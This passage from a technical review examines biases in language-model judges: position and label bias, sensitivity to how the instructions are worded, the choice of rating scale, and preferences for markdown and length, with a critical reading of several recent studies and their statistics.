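The researchers first shuffled the labels, for example to B, D, A, C. The letters no longer matched their usual positions, so any remaining preference for a letter had to come from the letter itself. Then they removed the labels and had the model choose an option by its content. They measured bias as the standard deviation of accuracy across the letters or positions of the correct option. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, it was 5.5 points with the normal prompt, 5.1 with shuffled labels and 1.0 with no labels,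 so most of this model's bias came from the letters.

Option position still affected the answers of some other models. Llama 30B and Falcon 40B kept a clear bias without labels, and the bias of two Llama 2 models grew slightly on some benchmarks, perhaps because their preferences for certain labels and certain positions had partly cancelled out. For the open models, removing the labels also meant that researchers had to compare the probabilities of whole options instead of single letters, which usually lowered accuracy.

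Measuring a model's choice by the probability it assigns to each answer letter may exaggerate the problem. *Look at the Text* (2024) compares that method with reading the answer the model writes, and argues that instruction-tuned models are more robust than the probabilities suggest. These experiments establish that models prefer some labels to others, but they used exam questions and older models, so they don't show how much of a current judge's position bias comes from a preference for certain letters.

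### The additive model

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues treat the probability of each label as a product of two factors: a prior preference for the label and the model's belief in the option attached to it. The prior includes any preference for the slot, because the two normally go together. With two answers, taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{first})}{P(\text{second})} = d + b.$$

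Here $d$ is the advantage that the judge sees in the content of the first answer, and $b$ is the slot offset, which is positive if the judge favours the first slot. Davidson and Beaver added an order effect to a standard statistical model of paired comparisons in 1977. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to 21 judges, with a separate $b$ for each.

Swapping the answers reverses the sign of $d$ but does not change $b$. A judge that always picks the more likely answer therefore changes its choice after a swap exactly when $|d|$ is smaller than $|b|$. The *BayesJudge* model of Zhang and colleagues has the same condition, with $\beta$ equal to half of $b$.

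If the judge's probabilities are available, comparing the answers in both orders is enough to calculate the content advantage $d$ and the slot offset $b$. Suppose a judge gives an answer a 90% chance of winning when it comes first and a 60% chance when it comes second. The log-odds are 2.20 and 0.41. Half their sum gives $d = 1.30$, and half their difference gives $b = 0.90$. The judge prefers this answer in either order, but the slot offset is more than two thirds as large as the content advantage.

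Cai and colleagues also work out when $b$ can be estimated without showing any pair twice. If X is shown before Y, Y before Z and Z before X, the three log-odds add up to $3b$ because the quality differences cancel. But if a leaderboard always puts the challenger first and the same baseline second, no amount of data will separate $b$ from quality. A judge that favours the first slot would give the same verdicts as an unbiased judge comparing the challengers with a weaker baseline.

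The flip condition becomes more complicated when a judge draws its verdict according to the probabilities instead of always taking the more likely answer. With $b = 1$ and two equally good answers, such a judge picks a different answer after the swap 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no slot offset. When $d = 3$, the figures are 13% and 9%. Close pairs therefore flip often even without position bias. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues on similar grounds that a judge which contradicts itself on close pairs is showing expected noise, which averages out over many comparisons. That is true of the random part, but the part due to $b$ cancels only if each system appears equally often in both slots.

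The additive model's weak point is its assumption that $b$ stays constant. The causal mask lets the first answer affect how the judge represents the second, so $d$ itself could change with the order. If it does, the content advantage is not a single value to which the slot adds a fixed amount.

### What the activations show

Some researchers have looked for these biases in the judge's activations, the numbers it computes between reading the prompt and writing the verdict. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) distinguishes three claims. Information is decodable if a small classifier, called a probe, can recover it from the activations. It has a causal influence if changing the activations changes the verdict. The paper leaves open the third claim, that the judge used the information to reach its own verdict.

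Their evidence for decodability comes mainly from LLMBar, a benchmark in which the worse answer looks better on the surface. The verdicts of 50 judges agreed with human labels only 45.6% of the time, even when averaged over both orders. Probes trained on the same judges' activations agreed 84.6% of the time. But the probes had learned from human labels on this benchmark, and always choosing the shorter answer matches about 80% of those labels. After Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of length, position and other surface features, the probes still agreed 68.6% of the time, compared with 50.7% for probes trained on scrambled labels. So the activations contain some information about quality that the verdicts don't reflect.

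Researchers tested for causes by changing the activations of 41 judges while the models were running. To test position bias, they switched off attention heads, the parallel units that each compute their own attention weights. Switching off the heads most involved reduced the bias by 33% to 54%, while switching off random heads reduced it by about 3%. Switching off heads selected on one benchmark reduced the bias by 51% on others. This is good evidence that a small group of heads accounts for a substantial part of the position bias in these open models. Roughly half of the bias remained, so other parts of the models must also contribute to it.

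The verdict also takes shape before the last layer. Mukherjee and Sitaram could change it by copying in activations from a run with altered input, starting at a median of 58% of the way through the layers. They could read the final verdict directly from the activations only from 91% onwards. These depths are approximate because they tested only ten points in each model. Still, the result makes it unlikely that all the bias arises when the judge picks a letter at the end.

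*Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines judges that score one answer at a time. The study added irrelevant cues to answers, such as a note that most reviewers had found the answer unhelpful, without changing their factual content. The cues shifted the activations of three open models in characteristic directions. From these activations, a classifier could tell answers with negative cues from the originals almost perfectly, even when the score had not changed.

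Xu and colleagues therefore also changed the activations directly. Adding the shift to the activations for an unaltered answer reproduced the biased score, and subtracting it from those for an altered answer brought the score close to normal. Random shifts of the same size had less than a tenth of the effect. They conclude that the direction is sufficient to control the bias, but don't claim that it is how the judge normally produces it. They estimated the directions from cases in which the cue had clearly moved the score, so the results don't show how common the bias is. Answer order was not among the seven cues they tested, and their judge saw only one answer at a time. The causal evidence for position bias comes from Mukherjee and Sitaram.

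### Does reasoning remove the effect?

If a judge worked out which answer was better before committing itself, order might stop mattering. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, tested this idea on multiple-choice questions. They placed the correct option at A, B, C or D for every question in MMLU, and measured the gap between a model's best and worst accuracy. The models answered directly or after the instruction to think step by step. The researchers repeated the second test in other languages, with a smaller sample. Some of the gaps, in percentage points:

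| Model | Direct answer, English | Step by step, English | Step by step, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12.1 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 20.8 |

Thinking step by step helped most of the models in English, but not DeepSeek V3.2 or GPT-5.2, and GPT-5.2 had a gap of over 20 points in Chinese. All these results are for models with thinking mode off. In thinking mode, a model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Li and colleagues report that turning it on reduced the gap for DeepSeek V3.2, while DeepSeek V4 already had little bias. They conclude that thinking models are nearly immune to position bias.

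That conclusion is broad for evidence from two models by one developer, and exam questions make immunity to order easier to achieve. A model can solve the question first and then look for its answer among the options. In the additive model, reasoning makes $|d|$ large, so the order stops mattering even if $b$ hasn't changed. A judge comparing two essays or research plans has no such answer to look for. Li and colleagues also kept the labels in alphabetical order, so their gaps combine a preference for certain labels with a preference for certain slots.

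Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Tampered ML*, tested reasoning models on a task closer to ordinary judging. They took experiment designs from published machine learning papers and added one methodological flaw to a copy of each. The typical design has about 1,050 words, and the flaw changes 2% of them. The judge saw each of the 1,858 pairs in both orders and had to pick the sounder design.

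Claude Opus 4.6 was right on about 66% of the individual verdicts, but it was right in both orders on only 43% of the pairs. It therefore got exactly one order right on about 46% of the pairs, which is its flip rate. The newer Claude Opus 5 was right in both orders on 77.9% of the pairs, and the published figures imply a flip rate between 16% and 20%. However, when Norman and colleagues tested Opus 4.6 on MT-Bench and JudgeBench, it flipped on less than 4% of the pairs.

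The benchmark somewhat exaggerates the problem. Ebadian and colleagues removed pairs that several models had solved in both orders, which leaves the harder ones. They also estimate, from a check by human experts, that about 14% of the pairs are invalid. And because each judge saw each order only once, some of the flips are random variation that would also appear if the same order were repeated. But that variation should favour both slots about equally, and when a model got only one order right, it was usually the one with the sound design first. Extended reasoning therefore does not eliminate position bias in these judges.

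To check whether the models just picked the first design when they couldn't find the flaw, Ebadian and colleagues had another model read the explanations for verdicts that were right in only one order. Opus 4.6 had identified the flaw in 92% of these cases, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 in 76%. They take this as evidence that the correct verdicts weren't lucky guesses. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the two designs differ in a single edit, and a model that picked the first one for no good reason would still have to mention that edit to justify its choice.

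Order also affected the reasoning even when a model's verdict was right in both orders. Several models wrote longer reasoning and reported lower confidence when the sound design came second. The effect was strongest in the Opus models, visible in GPT-5.5 and much weaker in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Lower confidence doesn't fully explain the extra length, because Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and three other models also reasoned longer on pairs where their reported confidence stayed the same.

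The additive model suggests one explanation. If a judge favours the first slot, the offset counts against a sound design in second place, so the decision is closer and may take more reasoning. Ebadian and colleagues instead suspect that reading the flawed design first changes how the model judges the sound one. The causal mask would allow such an effect, but a constant $b$ could not describe it.

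## How the wording of the instructions changes the verdict

Rewording the instructions can also change the verdict, even when the answers stay in the same order. Two research groups judging the same answers will rarely write identical instructions, so their results may differ even if they use the same judge model.

As with position bias, repeat noise would change some verdicts anyway, so prompt sensitivity counts only the change beyond it.

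### Separating wording from repeat noise

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, measure both parts. They send each item to the judge with one wording of the instructions, then send the identical prompt again, and do the same with a second wording. In one pair, for example, the first version asks whether a statement is factually correct and the other asks whether it is accurate. Both want YES or NO as the answer. The result is a difference between two agreement rates:

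$$\Delta = A_{\text{two wordings}} - A_{\text{same wording}}.$$

Each $A$ is the share of items on which two verdicts match. A negative $\Delta$ means that rewording costs agreement.

Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the coherence of 250 summaries on a scale from 1 to 5. Its two ratings of a summary matched 99.8% of the time when the prompt stayed the same, but only 79.2% of the time when the wording changed, so almost all of the changed ratings came from the wording.

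For DeepSeek V4 Flash, the difference is 0.616 − 0.670 = −0.054. This is just over a quarter the size of Claude Haiku 4.5's, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek's ratings are more stable. DeepSeek changed its rating on 33% of the summaries when the prompt stayed the same, and on 38% after a rewording. When ratings vary that often under an identical prompt, a rewording has little agreement left to reduce.

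A formula from the paper explains why noise hides the effect. Suppose a judge gives verdict $k$ with probability $p_k$ under one wording and $q_k$ under the other, and each run is independent. Two runs with different wordings match with probability $\sum_k p_k q_k$. Subtracting the average self-agreement under the two wordings gives

$$\Delta = \sum_k p_k q_k - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\sum_k p_k^2 + \sum_k q_k^2\Big) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k (p_k - q_k)^2.$$

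Suppose a rewording lowers the probability of YES from 60% to 40%. If the judge samples its verdict from these probabilities, $\Delta$ is −0.04. If it always gives the more probable answer, the verdict changes from YES to NO and $\Delta$ is −1. The rewording has the same effect on the probabilities in both cases, but the magnitude of $\Delta$ is 25 times as large when the judge doesn't sample.

Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore disregard results where the judge's self-agreement is below 0.90. They found that the software around a judge can lower self-agreement below that limit. When they ran Claude Haiku 4.5 through an agent program that sent the summaries in batches of fifty, its self-agreement on coherence fell from 0.998 to 0.684, and its agreement across wordings fell from 0.792 to 0.560. The difference between the two shrank to −0.124, so the judge would seem less sensitive to wording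 even though its ratings had become much less reliable.

### Results for 25 judges

JudgeSense contains 880 items from existing collections with human labels. The 25 judges come from eight companies, and all but one ran at temperature 0. The figures here are from the current version, since the authors withdrew the first. Each task has five wordings, and each item uses two of them. In the two tasks that compare texts, the judge also receives every item with the texts in both orders.

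| Task | Verdict | Items | Judges counted | Mean $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence of a summary | 1 to 5 | 250 | 19 | −0.181 |
| Factual accuracy of a statement | YES or NO | 250 | 24 | −0.057 |
| Preference between two responses | A or B | 130 | 20 | −0.045 |
| Relevance of two passages to a query | A or B | 250 | 24 | −0.034 |

Changing the wording altered about 18 more coherence ratings per 100 than repeating the same prompt did, when the noisy judges are left out. Including them lowers the difference to 15.8 per 100 and hardly changes the results for the other three tasks.

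By the formula above, $\Delta$ should be negative whenever two wordings have any effect, so the size of the loss matters more than its sign. Bellibatlu and colleagues set 0.02 as the smallest loss of practical importance, but they chose this threshold after seeing the first judge's results. They also grouped the judges by company, because models from one company share training data and methods and may share the same sensitivities. Seven of the 25 judges come from Alibaba, and treating them as independent evidence would make the results look too certain.

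With this grouping, the loss is reliably above the 0.02 threshold only for coherence and factual accuracy. The average loss for preference and relevance is also above 0.02, but the data are too uncertain to rule out a smaller loss. Preference narrowly fails the test after a correction for testing four tasks at once. With a threshold of 0.05, only coherence would have passed.

The judges differ most on coherence:

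| Judge | Agreement, two wordings | Agreement, same wording | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.668 | 1.000 | −0.332 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.688 | 0.986 | −0.298 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.736 | 0.916 | −0.180 |
| Mistral Medium | 0.892 | 0.978 | −0.086 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.840 | 0.902 | −0.062 |

Gemini 3.7 Flash has the smallest loss of the 19 judges, but its self-agreement is barely above the limit. Mistral Medium has a larger loss but changed only 11% of its ratings after a rewording, compared with 16% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Someone choosing a judge needs both columns, because variation between repeated runs and changes in wording both make results hard to reproduce.

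Larger models were not reliably more stable. Among three Qwen3 models, the loss on relevance was 0.032 with 8 billion parameters, 0.004 with 14 billion and 0.036 with 32 billion. Many of the figures for individual judges are also imprecise. On relevance, the effect for 13 of the 24 judges was too small for the test to detect reliably.

A rewording can also affect whether the judge gives a usable verdict. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused about a quarter of the relevance requests, which concerned medical texts about COVID-19, and many of its other replies didn't contain a readable A or B. These unreadable replies were more common in one set of prompts than in the other (33% against 12%). The judge's $\Delta$ of −0.158 on this task is therefore weak evidence of how it compares passages.

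Bellibatlu and colleagues did not have independent raters check that the wordings in each pair mean the same thing. If "factually correct" and "accurate" differ slightly in meaning, a judge that responds to the difference would be counted as unstable. This matters less for coherence, where all five wordings use "coherence" or "coherent" and describe the ends of the scale the same way. The largest losses therefore came from changes such as asking how coherent a text is instead of asking for a coherence rating.

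### A prompt test with two OpenAI judges

JudgeSense includes no OpenAI models, but *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested two, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, on ten questions, each with two answers of similar quality. Each judge compared every pair of answers 20 times with one prompt and 20 times with another. The majority verdict changed between prompts on two of the ten questions for GPT-4o-mini and on three for GPT-4.1-mini.

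Random variation between runs can explain only part of this. According to a simulation in the paper, a majority of 20 runs matches the majority of 50 runs about 97% of the time. Two separate majorities of 20 would therefore differ in about one case out of 20, or perhaps two if these questions were harder than average. But 20 cases are too few for a precise estimate. Even if they were independent, a result of 25% would be consistent with a true rate from about 11% to 47%.

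The two prompts that Yagubyan calls semantically equivalent differ in more than wording. One has the judge compare the answers on overall quality, helpfulness, correctness and completeness. The other names none of these criteria and has the judge think step by step and decide which answer better satisfies the user's request. Either the difference in criteria or the instruction to think step by step could have affected the verdicts, so the test measures the effect of replacing one reasonable prompt with another, which is broader than sensitivity to wording alone.

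### Cutoffs between scores

A rewording may make the judge slightly stricter or more lenient. We can model the judge as forming an impression of each summary on a continuous scale and giving a 4 when the impression lies between two cutoffs. If a new wording raises all the cutoffs a little, summaries that were just above one of them lose a point, and the others keep their ratings.

A scale from 1 to 5 has four cutoffs, while a yes-or-no question has one. Suppose the summaries are spread evenly over the five scores and the judge becomes stricter, raising each cutoff by a fifth of the distance between two scores. Moving each cutoff changes 4% of the ratings, so the same shift changes 16% of the ratings on the five-point scale but only 4% of the yes-or-no answers.

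Bellibatlu and colleagues tested whether the number of possible answers matters. They merged the ratings 4 and 5 into "high" and 1 to 3 into "low", then recalculated the loss on coherence. It fell from 0.181 to 0.074, which is only about a third larger than the loss for factual accuracy. About three fifths of the original loss therefore comes from having five scores to choose from, though this share depends on where the scale is split.

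Most changes also seem to be small. A version of Cohen's kappa that gives partial credit for near misses had a median of 0.82 across the judges, which is consistent with ratings that mostly move by one point. Moving cutoffs would produce this pattern, but so would random changes in ratings that were already close to a cutoff. If the cutoffs moved, one wording should produce higher ratings on average, but $\Delta$ can't show this because it counts changes without recording their direction. Bellibatlu and colleagues mention moving cutoffs as a possibility but did not test it.

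Yes-or-no judges may also look more stable than they are because they have only one cutoff. If a rewording lowers the probability of YES from 95% to 55%, a judge at temperature 0 still answers YES, and the verdict counts as unchanged.

### The rating scale

Researchers often choose a rating scale without much thought, but the choice can shift the scores. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten reasoning models rate 501 sentences for positivity and another 521 for toxicity. They used four scales (1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100) and three prompts of increasing detail. Between 10 and 15 people had rated each sentence from 1 to 7, and the researchers converted the models' scores to that scale.

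The scale from −3 to 3 caused most of the problems. It has seven whole-number scores, like the scale from 1 to 7, but its toxicity ratings were off by an average of 0.31 points, mostly upwards, compared with 0.13 points on the scale from 1 to 7. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that judges associate zero with "neutral" and therefore give harmless sentences, which should get −3, too high a score. They did not test this explanation directly, but it fits two of their results. Prompts that explained the scores in detail reduced the error, and the scale caused no such problem for positive and negative sentences, where zero does mean neutral.

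The judges were more accurate on the two finer scales. Their ratings differed from the human ratings by an average of about 0.44 points on the 0 to 1 and 0 to 100 scales, compared with 0.51 on the 1 to 7 scale and 0.58 on the −3 to 3 scale. Part of this advantage comes from rounding, because the human ratings are averages such as 4.4, which a judge restricted to whole numbers can't match. It is therefore unclear how much of the advantage reflects better judgment.

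These results concern the range of the scale. The order in which a rubric lists the scores can have an effect of its own.

### How the judge reads a criterion

A new wording may also change how the judge interprets the criterion. None of the JudgeSense prompts defines coherence, so the judge could take it to mean smooth transitions, a single topic or something else. This explanation is conjecture, because the experiment doesn't show which meaning the judge used.

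There is better evidence that judges respond when the instructions change the criterion itself. Vaugrante and Hagendorff gave their ten models 600 difficult exam questions, each with the correct answer and an answer written by Gemini 3.1 Pro. The judge had to decide whether Gemini's answer was right. The shortest and the longest prompt led to almost the same accuracy, 96.6% and 96.0%, but to different kinds of errors. These counts, each out of 12,000 verdicts, follow from the published totals:

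| Prompt | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Short | about 330 | about 76 |
| Long | about 249 | about 226 |

The judges rejected about three times as many right answers with the long prompt. That prompt includes a rule that one critical error makes the whole response false, even if the final answer looks plausible, which is a stricter standard than matching the correct result. It also contains 14 worked examples and a list of steps, and the experiment can't separate their effects from that of the rule.

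Some of these "errors" may be correct verdicts. The researchers treated a verdict as correct if at least 90% of their 60 judge set-ups agreed on it, and decided the other 47 questions by hand. A judge that followed the strict rule and rejected an answer for a real mistake in its reasoning could therefore be counted as wrong if most set-ups had accepted the answer.

Changing the criterion can also complicate a comparison between two experiments. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026) tested whether 13 chatbots adopt their users' opinions. In the first experiment, the user asked for the chatbot's opinion. In the second, the user argued for a position without asking. A judge read each conversation and decided whether the chatbot's last reply agreed with a claim, disagreed, stayed neutral or refused to engage. The median chatbot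 sided with the user, whichever position the user took, on 50% of topics in the first experiment and 79% in the second.

The judge's instructions also differed between the two experiments. In the second, Nogueira and colleagues told the judge to check whether the chatbot conceded or resisted the user's arguments, instead of looking for a stated opinion. That makes sense when nobody has asked for an opinion, but a reply that praises the user's argument might count as agreement under these instructions and as neutral under the earlier ones. Some of the rise from 50% to 79% could therefore come from the change in instructions. Running both sets of instructions on the same conversations would show how much.

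### Reasoning before the verdict

Small changes in a prompt can also determine whether the judge reasons before it answers. The study by Wang, Zhang and Choi, described earlier, is direct evidence that this reasoning affects verdicts, although it tested older models.

Yagubyan's prompts are weak evidence about the effect of reasoning, because the prompt with "think step by step", which generally led to less consistent verdicts, also left out the list of criteria. In JudgeSense, the judges had to return only a label, and the researchers switched off written reasoning where they could. Differences in reasoning are therefore unlikely to explain most of the losses there. Whether reasoning would make those judges less sensitive to wording remains untested.

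Vaugrante and Hagendorff compared low and medium reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers. On the exam questions, accuracy was 96.4% with low effort and 96.5% with medium, and the balance between the two kinds of errors hardly changed. However, the judges were given the correct answer and mostly needed to compare it with Gemini's. All ten models did some reasoning at both settings, so the test doesn't show what happens when a judge does none, or when it has to find the answer itself.

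### Prompt, scale and model compared

Vaugrante and Hagendorff conclude that the choice of model matters more than the prompt or the scale. For the rating tasks, they calculated how far the judge's average error moved when they changed one of these choices and kept the others fixed. The results are in points on the scale from 1 to 7:

| What changed | Positive or negative | Toxicity | Toxicity, without the −3 to 3 scale |
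|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt detail | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Scale | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Model | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The model had the largest effect on ratings of positive and negative sentences, but the scale mattered more for toxicity. The model has the largest effect in both tasks only when the scale from −3 to 3 is excluded. Its effect is also only slightly larger than the prompt's, and the largest single shift in toxicity ratings came from a change of scale (0.93 points, compared with 0.53 for a change of model).

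The evidence that the choice of model affects the verdicts is stronger on the exam questions. Changing the model altered 4.1% of the verdicts, changing the prompt 2.5% and changing the reasoning effort 2.0%. These figures include repeat noise, but by the formula for $\Delta$, two set-ups can't agree with each other more often than they agree with themselves on average, so the noise accounts for at most 2.0 percentage points. Changing the model therefore accounts for at least 2.1 points, and changing the prompt for at least 0.5.

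On the 47 questions where the set-ups disagreed most, changing the model altered 36.5% of the verdicts and changing the prompt 17.5%. Both figures are high partly because the researchers selected these questions for disagreement. Still, a low average can hide large effects on close cases, as it does with the order of answers.

No model was best under all conditions. GLM-5.3 agreed most closely with the human toxicity ratings in four of the twelve combinations of prompt and scale, but ranked as low as ninth out of ten in others. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked in the top three for positive and negative sentences on the seven-point scales, but between eighth and tenth on the scale from 0 to 100. The choice of judge may therefore depend on the prompt and scale used to test the models.

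Combining models reduces this dependence. Averaging three models with the same prompt and scale lowered the average error by 28% for positive and negative sentences and by 19% for toxicity. When the prompts and scales could also differ, the error fell by 37% and 35%.

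## How writing style distorts the verdict

A judge with a style bias may choose one of two answers because it is longer, sounds more confident or uses bullet points, even when both contain the same facts.

To measure this bias, researchers put the same content into two styles and ask the judge to choose. Here are two answers to a question about keeping basil fresh:

> Trim the stems and stand the basil in a glass of water. Keep the glass at room temperature, because cold turns the leaves black. Change the water every two days.

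> **Keeping basil fresh**
>
> - **Water:** Trim the stems and stand the basil in a glass of water.
> - **Temperature:** Keep the glass at room temperature, because cold turns the leaves black.
> - **Care:** Change the water every two days.

Both versions give the same three instructions, so an unbiased judge should call a tie or, over many such pairs, choose each style about equally often. Researchers show every pair in both orders and then calculate

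$$\text{style score} = \text{share of verdicts for style 1} - \text{share for style 2}.$$

The score runs from −1 to +1. If the judge never calls a tie, a score of +0.76 means it chose the first style 88% of the time.

The test only works if the content stays the same. A longer version may explain something that the shorter one leaves out, and a judge that picks it for that reason isn't biased.

### Markdown and plain prose

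Soumik, whose test with identical answers found almost no position bias, also tested the effect of markdown, the simple markup that chatbots use for headings, bullet points and bold text. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote answers to 50 questions, each once in markdown and once in plain prose. Five judges saw every pair in both orders and could call a tie. A positive score means that the judge preferred markdown:

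| Judge | All topics | Mathematics | Factual questions | Coding | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +1.00 | +0.90 | +0.85 | +0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.95 | +0.80 | +0.85 | +0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | +1.00 | +1.00 | +0.90 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.25 | +0.70 | +0.40 | +0.10 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | +0.35 | +0.40 | −0.15 | −0.45 |

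The first column also includes a fifth topic, instruction following. Each topic has only ten questions, or 20 verdicts per judge, so small differences between topics mean little. But Claude Sonnet 4 chose markdown in all 20 verdicts on mathematics and had no net preference in creative writing. That difference is too large to attribute to chance.

GPT-4o looks almost neutral overall, with an average of +0.10, because its preferences cancel out. It leaned towards markdown for factual questions and towards prose for creative writing. Someone who uses GPT-4o to grade only stories would therefore get a bias towards prose that isn't visible in the average.

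The first version of the paper reported scores from 0.76 to 0.92, but it always placed the markdown answer first, so a preference for the first slot counted as a preference for markdown. Soumik then added the reversed pairs and averaged the two orders. Some sentences in the paper still reflect the old results, including a claim that all five judges preferred shorter answers, which its table contradicts.

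The size of the correction suggests that GPT-4o may have a strong position bias, even though it passed the test with identical answers. If the old range covered all five judges and only the order changed, GPT-4o scored at least 0.76 with markdown first. To average 0.10, it must then have scored −0.56 or lower with markdown second, so it mostly chose the first answer whatever the format.

Reasoning helped somewhat. When Soumik required the judges to analyse the answers step by step, the score fell from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer judges may behave differently.

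### Is clear formatting part of quality?

One could argue that the judges are right to favor markdown. A list of steps is easier to follow than a paragraph, and a code block is easier to copy. If the user asked for bullet points, an answer without them is worse. Soumik's results by topic fit this argument, since most of the judges favored markdown most on technical and factual questions, where structure is more useful than in a story.

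The usual reply is to give people the same pairs. If readers also prefer the formatted version, that part of the judge's preference may reflect a real advantage. Only the excess counts as bias. Soumik and one volunteer each chose between the two versions of 30 answers, with the slots in random order:

| | Chose markdown | Chose prose | Markdown share without ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two human annotators | 57% | 43% | 57% |
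| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 3% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83% | 17% | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73% | 3% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 40% | 57% |

The last column, calculated from the other two, shows that Llama 3.3 70B's bias toward markdown is about as strong as Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Soumik puts Llama's gap to the human annotators at 17 percentage points, but this understates the bias because Llama chose a tie on almost a quarter of the pairs and the annotators never did. When Llama named a winner, it nearly always chose markdown.

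The human baseline comes from only two annotators, one of whom designed the study. They chose markdown 63% and 50% of the time and agreed on only 53% of the pairs, about what chance would produce. Soumik gives a margin of error of 13 points, but that doesn't account for how much other readers might differ from these two. Still, a 97% preference is so far from the human figure of 57% that a few more annotators would probably not close the gap.

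The annotators also saw markdown as real headings and bold text, while a language model receives the asterisks and number signs that produce them. This difference should have made markdown more attractive to the annotators than to the judges, so it can't easily explain why the judges liked it more.

The overall average only partly answers the objection, though, because Soumik doesn't give the human choices by topic. If readers want markdown for mathematics and prose for stories, a judge with the same preferences is partly following good taste, and the overall 57% can't show how much.

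Other evidence suggests that model judges exaggerate preferences people already have. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that, for research questions, both people and model judges preferred answers with more diverse citations. The preference was stronger in the judges, where it raised an answer's win rate by 5 to 8 percentage points, although they could not look up the sources.

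Human preferences are not a perfect standard either. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), participants chose research abstracts edited by a language model 45% of the time, compared with 27% to 28% each for abstracts written entirely by a person or by a model. This preference came mainly from participants who knew how each abstract had been produced, while those who had to guess showed no significant preference. Knowing how an abstract was produced may therefore have influenced participants more than its style did.

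The right baseline depends on what the judge is for. A leaderboard meant to predict what users will like should reproduce their taste for formatting, and only a stronger preference than theirs is an error. A judge that checks whether an answer is correct shouldn't reward formatting at all, even if people do. In either case, anyone who knows a judge's preferences can exploit them to raise a score without improving the content.

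### Why studies of length disagree

Verbosity bias is the best-known style bias, but recent measurements of it differ widely. Norman and colleagues found almost none in their 21 judges on MT-Bench. The correlation between the verdict and the difference in length was at most 0.0103, and for Llama 3.3 70B it was 0.0011. Soumik gave the same Llama model pairs of answers with similar content but different lengths, and its bias score was +0.44 in favour of the longer answer.

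The two studies measure different things. Let $L$ be the difference in length between two answers, $q$ the difference in quality as the judge sees it, and $c$ the bonus it gives for each extra word. If the verdict is roughly $v = q + cL$, then

$$\operatorname{Cov}(v, L) = \operatorname{Cov}(q, L) + c\operatorname{Var}(L).$$

The correlation of Norman and colleagues reflects the whole left side, but verbosity bias is only $c$. The other term, $\operatorname{Cov}(q, L)$, is rarely zero in ordinary answers because, as *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) points out, longer answers are often more informative. An unbiased judge should then choose the longer answer more than half the time, and a judge that chooses longer and shorter answers equally often may be penalising length.

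A correlation of 0.01 is surprisingly low for this reason. If length differences follow a bell curve, it means the judges choose the longer answer about 50.6% of the time. Either longer answers in MT-Bench are hardly better than shorter ones, or, which is hard to believe, all 21 judges penalise length by just enough to cancel the advantage.

A third explanation may be the way the correlation was calculated. Norman and colleagues combined verdicts from both orders. Suppose one answer is 200 words longer than the other and the judge picks it both times. The length difference between the first and second slots is +200 in one order and −200 in the other, so it changes sign when the verdict changes from "first" to "second". But if the difference is left at +200 after the swap, the two verdicts cancel out, and the correlation would be close to zero however strongly the judge favored long answers.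 Norman and colleagues don't specify how they recorded the lengths after a swap.

They warn that they used only one set of instructions and that verbosity bias may persist elsewhere. They still recommend giving this bias less emphasis in standard pairwise comparisons, but these correlations are too ambiguous to support that advice.

Soumik's design tries to make $\operatorname{Cov}(q, L)$ zero. Gemini 2.5 Flash expanded 50 short answers without adding new facts. The short versions had 64 words on average and the long ones 178. He also took 25 detailed answers and cut each to about 40% of its length, so that the longer version was clearly more complete:

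| Judge | Longer over shorter, similar content | Chose complete over truncated answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% |

Claude Sonnet 4's score of −0.12 is weak evidence for Soumik's conclusion that it prefers concise answers. With 50 pairs, that score means only six more verdicts for the shorter answer than for the longer one, which could easily be chance. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, Claude's score rose to +0.06 and GPT-4o's to +0.26. The same instruction that reduced the preference for markdown therefore made these two judges more favourable to longer answers.

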